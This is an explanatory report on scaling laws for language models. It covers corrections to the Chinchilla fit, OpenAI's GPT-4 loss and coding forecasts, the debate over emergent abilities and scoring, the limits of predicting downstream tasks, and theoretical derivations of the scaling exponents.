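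DeepMind's search program had stopped before it found the best constants because the team had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers small enough to trigger the stopping rule. Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed this. They had also rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 in print, which inflates the last term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The table shows what each set of constants gives for Chinchilla.

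| Part of Chinchilla's predicted loss | Constants as printed | Before rounding | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss | 1.690 | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Limited model size | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Limited data | 0.163 | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Total | 1.94 | 1.92 | 1.97 |

The total losses differ by less than 3%, but the reducible loss is 0.25 with the printed constants and 0.16 with the replication's. A forecaster using the printed constants would therefore expect much more improvement from further scaling than one using the replication's.

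The faulty fit's error margins were also far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that margins that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. The fit implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter. DeepMind avoided that mistake because it did not rely on the formula alone, and it trained Chinchilla on 20. The corrected fit gives about 20, in line with DeepMind's other two methods, so the replication strengthened the practical advice. For runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, however, the corrected fit is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter, so the model could have anywhere from 650 billion to 2 trillion parameters.

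The ratio of 20 also applies only to getting the lowest loss from a given training budget. Many developers now train smaller models on much more text than the ratio suggests, because smaller models cost less to run.

### The forecast of GPT-4's loss

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a much longer extrapolation. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on its own source code, which was not in the training data, by fitting a power law with an irreducible loss to models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run. OpenAI reported that the forecast was highly accurate, and its chart shows GPT-4 close to the fitted line.

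The report does not give the size of the error. OpenAI also withheld the model's size, training compute and data, and the chart shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the small runs or refit the curve. They also cannot tell whether OpenAI made other forecasts that failed, because it published this one only after it knew the result.

OpenAI had worked to make the loss predictable because a run of that size is too expensive to repeat with different settings. Its engineers developed training methods that behaved consistently from small models to large ones, and used the forecast to check them. A final loss well above the curve could have been a sign of a fault in the training. The result is good evidence that a careful team can predict its own model's loss across four orders of magnitude of compute, but weaker evidence about what would happen with a different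 training recipe. OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's results on a set of programming problems, which is harder than forecasting loss.

### How far the curves can be trusted

Researchers outside the large companies can now run similar tests in the open. The Marin Community, an open research project, trained a set of 88 models called Delphi by a single recipe. Eighty-one of them used up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP each, and the other seven used between 10²¹ and 10²³, up to 333 times as much as the largest of the 81. According to *Meta Models* (2026), the team's advance forecast of the loss for the seven larger runs was off by 0.018 on average. A plain Chinchilla formula fitted to the 81 smaller runs was off by 0.149, about eight times as much. For comparison, the losses that the Chinchilla formula predicts for Gopher and Chinchilla, using its published constants, differ by only 0.06.

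*Meta Models* reduced the average error to 0.009 by adding a learned statistical correction to the Chinchilla formula, but the results of the large runs were available by then. The corrected formula was still off by 0.032 on the largest run.

Scaling laws also worked well in a test outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted one to models of particle-physics data and used it to predict the loss of five later models, with up to 113 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The worst error was 0.66%. The researchers had tried several learning rates and random starting points for each small model and kept the best run, so badly tuned models did not distort the curve.

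*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) shows that such care matters most at the two ends of the fitted range. Suppose a team trains five models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, fits a straight line to their losses on logarithmic axes, and extends it to a model with 100 times the compute of the largest. If the largest model's measured loss is 1% too high, the forecast will also be about 1% too high. The same error in the middle model would raise the forecast by only 0.2%, and in the smallest model it would lower the forecast by 0.6%. Small models are often the easiest to get wrong, as the trouble with embeddings suggests.

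The choice of formula matters too. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to the same 117 models of computer code. The Chinchilla formula gave an irreducible loss of about 0.2, with an average error of 1.03%. A more flexible formula called Farseer fit better, with an average error of 0.82%, but gave an irreducible loss of zero. That is hard to believe, because it would mean that a large enough model could predict every token of a program, including the names that programmers invent.

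*Skaling* (2026) tried a formula in which model size and data interact, as in one of Kaplan and colleagues' equations, instead of contributing separately to the loss, as in Chinchilla's. On one set of runs, both formulas accounted for more than 99% of the variation in loss. For models larger than those used in the fit, Chinchilla's error was about 1.5% and the new formula's about 0.5%. On the runs furthest from those used in the fit, the errors were nearly equal, at 2.5% and 2.3%.

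Even if everyone agrees on the formula, the data may not determine its constants. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) applied the standard fitting method to four published sets of runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data and the Delphi models, then looked for other constants that fitted at least as well. When they extended the resulting curves to 300 times the largest run, estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

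Part of that disagreement came from poor searching, because the standard method's fitting error was between 2% and 180% above the minimum. Better searching does not always remove the disagreement. In an artificial example, two curves with fitting errors within 1% of the minimum disagreed by a factor of 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei therefore propose reporting the whole range of good fits. Their program divides the possible constants into regions, calculates the smallest error that any curve in each region could have, and discards the regions where even that error is too large for a good fit.

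On the printed Chinchilla formula, 14 times more compute would lower Chinchilla's loss by only about 0.08, so forecasters can predict a run's loss fairly well and still be badly wrong about how much compute a target loss requires. Theory might narrow the range of compute estimates. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents for model size and data are both fixed at one third, which would leave fewer constants to fit.

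### Accurate losses and bad advice

The same property explains how Kaplan and colleagues could fit their data so well and still give bad advice on model size. At 10²¹ FLOP, their rule recommends 4.7 billion parameters, while the rule from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind recommends 2.9 billion. The DeepMind team trained models close to both sizes, and the smaller one did better. The gap between the rules widens with compute because their exponents differ. At Gopher's compute budget, Kaplan's rule recommends about 480 billion parameters and DeepMind's about 69 billion.

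With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, the 480-billion-parameter model would have a loss of about 2.01, only 2% worse than Chinchilla's. Although a 2% error would look respectable in a loss forecast, the developer would have wasted most of the compute, because a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter could reach the same loss with about 30% of it.

A loss forecast predicts the result of repeating a recipe at a larger scale, whereas advice on how to divide a compute budget requires comparing different recipes, some of which the developer may never have tried. Kaplan and colleagues had trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude, but they had not trained short runs with learning-rate schedules matched to their length. More runs of the same kind would have made the fit look more convincing without revealing the problem.

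Accurately forecasting loss for one training recipe and one kind of text does not guarantee accurate forecasts for others. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how well the Delphi models predicted worked solutions to school mathematics problems. The curve relating compute to loss on these solutions became inaccurate when the fit excluded enough of the larger models. The relationship was also much less regular in model families that had received further training after pre-training.

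## Predicting test scores from loss

Even with a perfect forecast of a planned model's loss, a developer would not know whether the model will write working programs or pass a chemistry exam. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, most of which has nothing to do with either. To predict ability, a forecaster also has to estimate how a model's loss relates to its score on a downstream task, meaning a task that people care about for its own sake.

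Meta forecast the test scores of its Llama 3 models in two steps, according to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025). It first fitted a curve relating training compute to the models' loss on the correct answers to a test. It then fitted an S-shaped curve relating that loss to the share of questions answered correctly. Fitting the second curve requires small models that can already answer some of the questions. If they all score zero, the data do not show where the curve starts to rise.

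*Small-Scale Experiments* cites a 2025 finding that pre-training loss corresponds closely to ability across models of different sizes and designs, provided they were all trained on the same data. This condition is a serious restriction because developers often change their data from one generation of models to the next.

### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", and collected dozens of examples. On a test of short sums and multiplications, the GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10²³ FLOP. On the MMLU exam questions, models trained with about 10²² FLOP did no better than guessing, but models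 trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute scored far higher.

Trend extrapolation is useless when scores have stayed at the level of guessing, because it predicts only that they will stay there. Reasoning about causes did not always work either. Given one example, GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the cause, and proposed a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change, using about eight times GPT-3's compute.

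### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

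| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Correct tokens out of ten, on average | Answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 7 | 2.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 9.9 | 90% |

Moving from the first row to the second almost halves the loss but adds less than three points to the score for whole answers. The next step adds 32 points. A short test makes this jump look even sharper, because a model in the first row has a 91% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions. A chart of the last column would show several models that apparently can't do the task, followed by one that can, even though the middle columns improve steadily.

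Schaeffer and his co-authors tested this account on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted how many tokens in an answer needed correcting, the models improved gradually with size. When they kept the original scoring but asked many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, they found that over 92% of reported emergent abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores. One required an exact match with the target text, and the other gave credit on a multiple-choice question only if the right option had the highest probability. They also applied a strict score to networks that reconstruct images and produced a jump where nobody had reported one.

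Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They measured the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks and found that it improved among small models whose scores were flat. But they considered the lack of partial credit "at best an incomplete explanation", because jumps also appeared on tasks where the model only has to choose a category.

### What the scoring argument leaves open

The argument shows how steady improvement can look sudden. But for many purposes the strict score, in the last column of the table, is the right one. For example, a bank transfer goes to the wrong account if one digit of the account number is wrong.

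Predicting when that column will rise is also harder than the example suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that errors on different tokens are not really independent. Suppose a model gets each token of a ten-token answer right 90% of the time. If all its errors fall in the same 10% of answers, it gets the other 90% entirely right, but if every answer contains exactly one error, it gets none entirely right.

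Some jumps also remain when the scoring changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on MMLU and a similar Chinese test by the probability they gave to the correct answer and by the Brier score, which is based on the squared errors in a model's probabilities. Both of these continuous measures, like ordinary accuracy, improved markedly only after pre-training loss fell below a certain value. The mirage paper had used the Brier score to make jumps disappear in LaMDA's results, so changing the measure seems to remove the jump on some tasks and leave it on others.

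Chance also affects the results. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained on addition from different random starting points and found that their results fell into two clusters. The clusters remained under a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. A developer who trains only one large model may therefore get a result from either cluster. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, counts such clusters among the discontinuities that continuous measures do not remove. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported cases of emergence but not all, since researchers have also observed sharp changes inside networks during a single training run.

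### GPT-4's coding score

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, from models that had used at most a thousandth of its compute. It avoided part of the scoring problem by predicting a smoother quantity. For each problem it took the logarithm of the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts that worked. It then averaged these logarithms over many problems and fitted the formula

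−average log pass rate = constant / compute^exponent

OpenAI registered its predictions before training ended, using only information from before it began. It left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, which OpenAI charted in its report. OpenAI said its forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

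This forecast succeeded over a large range of compute, but it covers less than a forecast of the ordinary score would. If a model passes one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its average pass rate is 50%, while the average of the logarithms corresponds to 30%. The method also requires every small model in the fit to solve each problem at least once, given enough attempts, so it excludes problems the small models cannot solve, which is where a new ability would show up. OpenAI suspected that the formula also held for those problems but had no practical way to check.

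OpenAI's report also describes a test on which the trend reversed. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) presented 11 datasets, collected through a public contest, on which larger models do worse. One task from the contest, Hindsight Neglect, tests whether a model judges the decision to take a bet by the odds rather than by how the bet turned out. Earlier models had got worse at this as they grew, so anyone extending the trend would have expected GPT-4 to do poorly, but it did better than those models.

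### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They found that ranking the answer options makes scores hard to predict, even though a test that only requires ranking a few options looks easier to forecast than a programming test.

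The calculation of a multiple-choice score starts with the probability that a model gives to the correct answer among everything it could write next. On ARC Challenge, a benchmark of school science questions, this probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. The next step considers only the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. After that step, only 40% of the questions showed such a strong correlation. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the relation further.

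Test scores are hard to predict from loss because they also depend on how the model spreads probability across the wrong options. Suppose a question has four options and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.4. If the other three have 0.2 each, the model answers correctly. If one of them has 0.6, it answers wrongly. Even an accurate forecast of the 0.4 does not distinguish between these cases. The errors do not cancel over a whole test, because moving probability from one wrong option to another can change whether the model answers correctly, depending on how close each option's probability was to that of the correct one.

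This also weakened a remedy from Schaeffer's 2023 paper, which was to switch to the Brier score. That score depends on the wrong options too, so switching to it did not restore the lost relation with compute. Schaeffer and colleagues now suggested forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question. They found that these probabilities tend to rise with that of the correct option, but with a spread of several orders of magnitude, so they left open whether such forecasts would work.

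### How often the second relation holds

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Scores followed a straight line when plotted against a suitable transformation of the loss, such as an exponential, on only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%). On the rest, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped, varied too much to interpret or showed no trend.

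Even the comparison between two training datasets could depend on the text used to measure loss. One test asks conversational questions about a passage. At a given loss on ordinary web text, models trained on the RedPajama dataset did better on this test than models trained on the C4 dataset. When Lourie and colleagues kept the same models and answers but measured loss on computer code, the C4 models did better at a given loss.

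They also compared two research teams' results on ten tasks that both had used, and highlighted three on which the trends differed. On a test of common-sense questions, one team's scores rose and fell irregularly while the other's followed a clean curve. The teams had used different numbers of answer options, among other differences. On a reading test, one team saw no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

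The 39% comes from one collection of tasks and one kind of curve, so it is not a general failure rate for forecasts. It also counts a sudden S-shaped rise as a failure, because such a rise is hard to extrapolate from its early part. Lourie and colleagues limited their conclusion to current practice and thought better methods might overcome the difficulty, as happened with neural network training, which was once notoriously unreliable. Still, a forecaster who picks a new task should not assume it will scale as smoothly as loss does.

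### Newer methods

Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, tried to do without the step through loss. An error in a loss forecast can grow when a second curve converts it into a score. In the ten-token example, if the loss per token turns out 0.03 higher than predicted, a forecast score of 35% becomes 26%. They therefore fitted scores directly to training compute:

−log(accuracy) = constant / compute^exponent

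For multiple-choice tests, they first adjusted the accuracy for guessing. The formula produces an S-shaped curve. With an exponent of 0.2, for instance, ten times the compute would raise accuracy from 5% to 15%, from 50% to 65%, or from 90% to 94%.

They chose this formula because it matched their data, but it also follows from the simple model behind the table above. In that model, accuracy is p¹⁰, so −log(accuracy) is ten times the loss per token and follows a power law if the loss does. OpenAI's coding forecast used almost the same expression. The agreement is encouraging, but the derivation assumes independent errors and no irreducible loss, and does not cover multiple-choice tests.

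On twelve benchmarks, the formula predicted the accuracy of larger models with an average error of 2 percentage points. The worst error, 5.6 points, was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The forecasts extended to only 6.7 times the compute used in the fit, and the fit excluded any result less than five points above guessing, so they provide little evidence about predicting abilities that small models lack.

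*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces formulas with a neural network that predicts a model's later scores from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve, and it also worked on model families that were not in its training data. But because it only fits patterns, it doesn't explain why scores rise, and so gives no way to tell in advance where it will fail.

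*Hinted Scaling Laws* is the most direct attempt to predict an ability before it appears. It made benchmarks easier by giving models part of a worked solution, so that even small models scored above zero. One version showed the opening of the solution, and another showed the whole solution with some words hidden. Without hints, the Delphi models described earlier scored close to zero on GSM8K until about 10²² FLOP. With half the words of the solution visible, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upwards scored above 7%.

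More hints affected scores much as more compute did. The researchers fitted a single S-shaped curve in which the score depends on a weighted sum of the hint level and the logarithm of compute. They estimated the weights from small models with hints, then set the hint level to zero to forecast the score of a large model without hints. Using models with at most 10²⁰ FLOP, they predicted the GSM8K score of a model with a thousand times as much compute to within 3 points of its actual 25.9%. A standard curve fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low, and adding models with up to 10²² FLOP reduced that curve's error only to 12 points. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

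If this result holds up, a score of zero no longer rules out a forecast. But the large models already existed when the researchers developed the method, so it hasn't been tested as strictly as OpenAI's registered prediction was. The GSM8K forecast also used a third kind of hint, in which a stronger model that had seen the solution influenced the choice of each token. For problems that nobody has solved, a forecaster would have no solution to reveal and perhaps no stronger model to use.

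### The sceptics' case

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that people misread scaling laws as forecasts of what AI will be able to do. The laws predict how well a model guesses the next word, which hardly matters to users, who care about new abilities. No law predicts that these will keep arriving as models grow. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that a smoothly changing measure would make abilities predictable, but they thought such measures were hard to find, especially for tasks that combine several skills.

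The psychologist Gary Marcus had made a similar objection in March 2022 and restates it in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025). He argued that predicting words is not the same as genuine comprehension, and that scaling laws are observations that might stop holding, as Moore's law for computer chips arguably had. Several leading figures in AI responded with ridicule. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote, "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic", which did not address the argument.

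Bowman (2023) pointed out in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* that although scaling laws do not show which skills a model will gain or when, lower loss goes with greater average usefulness across many tasks. A company training a larger model is therefore "buying a mystery box", likely to contain valuable abilities that nobody can name beforehand. GPT-3 had been public for months before researchers discovered that it reasons better when asked to write out its steps. Forecasters could not have predicted that ability from any curve, because nobody had yet thought to test for it.

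The sceptics' objection also applies to forecasts of stagnation. If scaling laws don't predict abilities, they can't show that abilities will stop improving. Narayanan and Kapoor saw virtually no chance that scaling alone would lead to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any economically valuable job as well as a person. But they also relied on the premise that language models can do little beyond the tasks in their training data. They called the evidence for this incomplete but leaned towards it, partly because the models did poorly on tests of unfamiliar problems.

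Later models did much better on such tests. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, whose training included some of the public examples, scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles designed to test how well a system picks up new rules. GPT-4o, released seven months earlier, had scored about 5%. The Olympiad gold medals followed in July 2025. These results count against the premise, but they do not refute the claim about scaling alone, because the newer systems also had extra training in reasoning and used far more inference compute, the compute a model uses while it answers. Someone who had heard only that scaling was not enough might still have been badly surprised by what developers achieved once they added other methods.

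Marcus expected long reasoning to help at least for a while, mainly in mathematics and coding, where developers can produce large amounts of verified training data. He doubted that the gains would carry over to open-ended work. METR's evaluations from late 2026, in which models did worse on work that required judgement, give this prediction some support. In 2022 he had made the broader claim that deep learning was hitting a wall. A year later GPT-4 scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%.

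## Deriving scaling exponents from theory

The scaling laws described so far came from fitting curves to trained models. If theory could supply the exponent, a forecaster would know how quickly loss falls without first training a series of models, and might also know where the power law stops holding. Theorists have traced the exponent to the geometry of the data, to the statistics of language and to the way networks turn scores into probabilities. They disagree about whether a different kind of text would give a different exponent.

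### Dividing up the data

Real data vary in far fewer ways than their raw size suggests. A photograph may contain a million numbers, but most random combinations of that many numbers look like static. Real photographs lie close to a curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible images. The number of independent directions along that surface is its intrinsic dimension, d. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, proposed that d determines how fast loss falls as a model grows.

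Suppose a network divides the surface into small d-dimensional cubes with sides of length s and fits a simple function inside each. It needs about s^−d cubes. If each cube uses a fixed number of parameters, the total number of parameters, N, is proportional to s^−d. Many networks compute piecewise-linear functions, which consist of flat pieces joined at their edges. A flat piece follows the slope of a smooth function but misses its curvature, so its error is proportional to s². Squaring the error gives the loss:

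loss ∝ s⁴ ∝ N^(−4/d)

The same exponent applies to a language model's reducible loss, because small errors in its probabilities also raise the loss in proportion to their square.

With 8 dimensions the exponent is 0.5. Halving the side of each cube then takes 2⁸, or 256, times as many parameters and cuts the loss to a sixteenth. With 40 dimensions the exponent is 0.1. Halving the side then takes about a trillion times as many parameters, and halving the loss takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many. This would explain why power laws can hold over so many orders of magnitude, since even a huge increase in the number of parameters improves the model's resolution only slightly.

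Sharma and Kaplan pointed out that inferring the dimension d from the exponent would make the theory circular, so they measured d separately, from the distances between a network's internal representations of different examples. In d dimensions, the chance that an example's second-nearest neighbour is more than twice as far away as its nearest is 2^−d, which is one in four in two dimensions and about one in a thousand in ten.

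The theory did well when they controlled the task. They trained small networks to imitate a fixed random network with 2 to 19 inputs, and the measured dimension closely matched 4 divided by the exponent. When they replaced the squared error with other powers of the error, the exponent changed as the derivation implies. They also combined a three-input task with an independent six-input task. The theory implies that a network can learn the two parts separately, so the harder part determines the overall exponent, and the measured exponent matched that of the six-input task. A simple image classifier also fitted the formula well.

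Language was a weaker case. The exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues had fitted for parameters corresponds to about 53 dimensions, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 in a small GPT-2 model, which would give an exponent of 0.044 or less. Strictly, 4/d is only a lower bound on the exponent, because the network may learn a simpler function than the derivation assumes. The fitted 0.076 satisfies this bound, but so does the much larger exponent of 0.34 from the Chinchilla formula, so the theory rules out very little here. The measurement of dimension is also doubtful, because the method becomes unreliable above about 20 dimensions and gave only about 7 when all the examples came from a single passage.

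*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) traced the exponents for both data and parameters to the same intrinsic dimension. Merging an image classifier's categories into broader ones left its data exponent unchanged, which suggests that the structure of the inputs matters more than the task. For text, researchers can measure that structure more directly, in the words.

### How much context the data can support

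Cagnetta and colleagues start from the idea that a model needs more text to learn longer-range patterns. A small collection of text is enough to show which words tend to follow one another. The relation between words thirty tokens apart is much weaker, and in a small sample it looks the same as coincidence. As the collection grows, the model can detect weaker patterns and use more of the preceding text. The theory, published in February 2026, calculates the data exponent from two statistics.

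One statistic, γ (gamma), describes how much extra context helps prediction. The conditional entropy is the lowest possible average loss when predicting a token from the n tokens before it. As n grows, this loss falls towards a floor, and the part above the floor is roughly proportional to n^−γ. In TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, γ is 0.325, so doubling the context removes about 20% of the loss above the floor.

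The other statistic, β (beta), describes how quickly tokens become unrelated as the distance between them grows. For every pair of tokens in the vocabulary, the researchers measured how often one appears exactly n places after the other, then subtracted the frequency expected if the two were unrelated. This gave them a table for each distance, which they summarised by its largest singular value, a measure of the strongest pattern in the table. This value is roughly proportional to n^−β. In TinyStories β is 0.88, so doubling the distance cuts the value by almost half.

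Frequencies estimated from P tokens of text have random errors proportional to 1/√P. A model can learn to use tokens at distance n only if the correlation at that distance, n^−β, rises above this noise. The longest usable context, n*, is the distance at which the two are equal:

n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

Because the loss above the floor is proportional to n^−γ, substituting n* for n gives

reducible loss ∝ (n*)^(−γ) ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

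For TinyStories, the exponent is 0.325/(2 × 0.88), or about 0.185. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, it is 0.265/(2 × 0.94), or about 0.141. With ten times as much TinyStories text, a model could use about 3.7 times as much context, and its reducible loss would fall by about 35%.

The derivation assumes that a model quickly learns to make good use of any context within its reach, so its performance is limited by how much context it can reach. Cagnetta and colleagues checked this for contexts of up to 12 tokens. Once a model had enough text to use such a context, its remaining loss fell faster than the formula predicts for the overall loss, as the theory requires. They expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks, which would learn more slowly.

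To test the formula, they trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on different amounts of text from each collection, and LLaMA-style models on TinyStories. They made the models large enough that only the amount of text limited them. The table compares the predictions with exponents fitted to the eight smallest amounts of text.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ, the benefit of context | 0.325 | 0.265 |
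| β, the decay of correlations | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 | 0.141 |
| Range of the prediction | 0.172–0.198 | 0.116–0.166 |
| Range fitted to trained models | 0.173–0.185 | 0.147–0.161 |

This is a good match for a formula with no constants adjusted to fit the learning curves. The match weakened as the amount of text increased. With twelve amounts of TinyStories text instead of eight, the fitted range fell to 0.149–0.175. The researchers had expected the formula to fail once the usable context approached the models' maximum context length. An irreducible loss would also flatten the curve.

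Cagnetta and colleagues also tested the mechanism behind the exponent. The theory predicts that learning curves for different context lengths are copies of one curve, shifted by amounts that depend on γ and β. When they undid the shifts, the curves for the GPT-2-style models nearly coincided. The LLaMA-style curves lined up best with β at about 0.65, well below the measured 0.88. Using 0.65 in the formula would give an exponent of 0.25, but the overall loss of those models still fitted an exponent of 0.185. They did not explain this discrepancy.

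Their largest collections reveal correlations over only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Commercial developers train on trillions of tokens, with contexts of 100,000 tokens or more, and the researchers say it is unclear whether the theory applies at that scale. The WikiText correlations start to fall at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, so the theory implies that the exponent should change once there is enough text to reveal patterns at those distances.

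Measuring γ also poses a practical problem because it requires trained models. The number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length, so nobody can count them all. The researchers instead took the model trained on the most text and measured how its loss fell as the context grew longer. For WikiText, their central estimate of γ is based on three data points. Other network designs gave similar results, as did a method that looks up matching passages instead of using a neural network, so γ seems to be a property of the text. But a forecaster with a new collection of text would have to train a good model on it before calculating the exponent, which removes much of the advantage over fitting a curve.

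### Exponents that do not depend on the text

Liu and Gore argued in June 2026 that all current language models share the same exponents: 1/3 for training time, 1/3 for model size and 1/6 for compute. In their view, the training text and the network's design change only the constants that multiply each power law.

The exponent for training time comes from *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026). A language model scores each possible next token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. In many contexts one or a few tokens are much more likely than the rest, so the model needs large differences between its scores to match the true probabilities.

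Let s be the typical spread of the scores. Once s is large, the model is nearly certain in most contexts, and the remaining loss comes mainly from contexts in which the two highest scores are almost tied. The share of these near-ties is proportional to 1/s, and so is the loss. The slope of the loss is then proportional to 1/s². Training increases s at a rate proportional to this slope:

ds/dt ∝ 1/s², so s ∝ t^(1/3) and loss ∝ 1/s ∝ t^(−1/3)

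Each increase in the spread therefore makes the next one slower. Eight times as much training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates over all steps, halves this part of the loss. If every step uses new text, that sum grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, which gives a data exponent of 1/3. The text must contain near-ties and many fairly predictable tokens, but its other properties do not affect the exponent. The derivation applies only while the spread is large but still far below the spread that would match the text.

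The exponent for model size combines two other effects. The first depends on a network's width, which is the length of the list of numbers it uses to represent each token. Models represent many more features than the width has room for, so the features interfere with one another, which adds a loss proportional to 1/width. The second depends on depth, the number of layers. Successive layers seem to make similar small corrections whose errors partly cancel, which leaves a loss proportional to 1/depth. The number of parameters, N, is roughly 12 × width² × depth. If a developer increases width and depth by the same factor, both grow as N^(1/3), so the loss from limited size falls as N^(−1/3). If parameters and training tokens grow in proportion, each grows as the square root of compute, so this loss falls as compute^(−1/6).

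| Resource | Kaplan and colleagues | Chinchilla, as published | Chinchilla, replication | Liu and Gore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Parameters | 0.076 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Compute | 0.050 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

The compute exponents for Chinchilla follow from the two above them. Liu and Gore cite both data exponents, 0.28 and 0.37, as close to 1/3. Both are based on DeepMind's training runs, but 0.28 came from a faulty fit, so the replication's 0.37 is the fairer comparison. The difference of about 0.04 between 0.37 and 1/3 matters in a long forecast. With a thousand times more text, the part of the loss due to limited data would fall to 10% of its starting value with an exponent of 1/3, and to 8% with an exponent of 0.37.

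Separate evidence comes from Pythia, a family of open models whose developers released copies saved throughout training. When Liu and Gore let the time exponent vary, the best-fitting values for four of these models were between 0.31 and 0.37. The evidence for the effects of width and depth is weaker, because Liu and Gore fitted three constants to only six Pythia models. They found better support in the Chinchilla data, after excluding runs trained on too little text.

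The exponent for model size also depends partly on observation. The theory of depth allowed the loss to be proportional to either 1/depth or 1/depth³, and the researchers chose 1/depth because it matched real models. If they had chosen 1/depth³, the best division between width and depth would have given a model-size exponent of 3/7, or about 0.43.

The explanation for the time exponent has changed once. In February Liu and colleagues attributed it to the softmax that produces the next-token probabilities. In the Pythia models, however, the spread of the output scores eventually stopped growing, while the loss kept falling at the same rate. In September *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, 2026) showed that any softmax in the network can produce the exponent if it has to learn sharply peaked probabilities. Liu and colleagues now think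 the likely cause is attention, which uses a softmax to decide which earlier tokens to draw on. The scores in some of Pythia's attention units were still growing at about the predicted rate late in training.

They tested this by training a small model to copy the output scores of an already trained one, which bypasses the output softmax. The spread of the output scores levelled off, but the loss still fell with an exponent of about 1/3, so the output softmax cannot be the only cause. The result also shows that a matching exponent does not confirm the proposed mechanism, because 1/3 fitted the data equally well when its proposers attributed it to the wrong part of the network.

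### Whether the two theories conflict

The two theories can't both be true in general, because Cagnetta and colleagues expect the data exponent to vary with the text and Liu and Gore do not. Liu and Gore suggest that each theory applies to a different stage of training. In their account, a model's probabilities are fairly flat early on, the softmax has little effect and the exponent depends on the data. Later, the probabilities become peaked and the exponent settles at 1/3.

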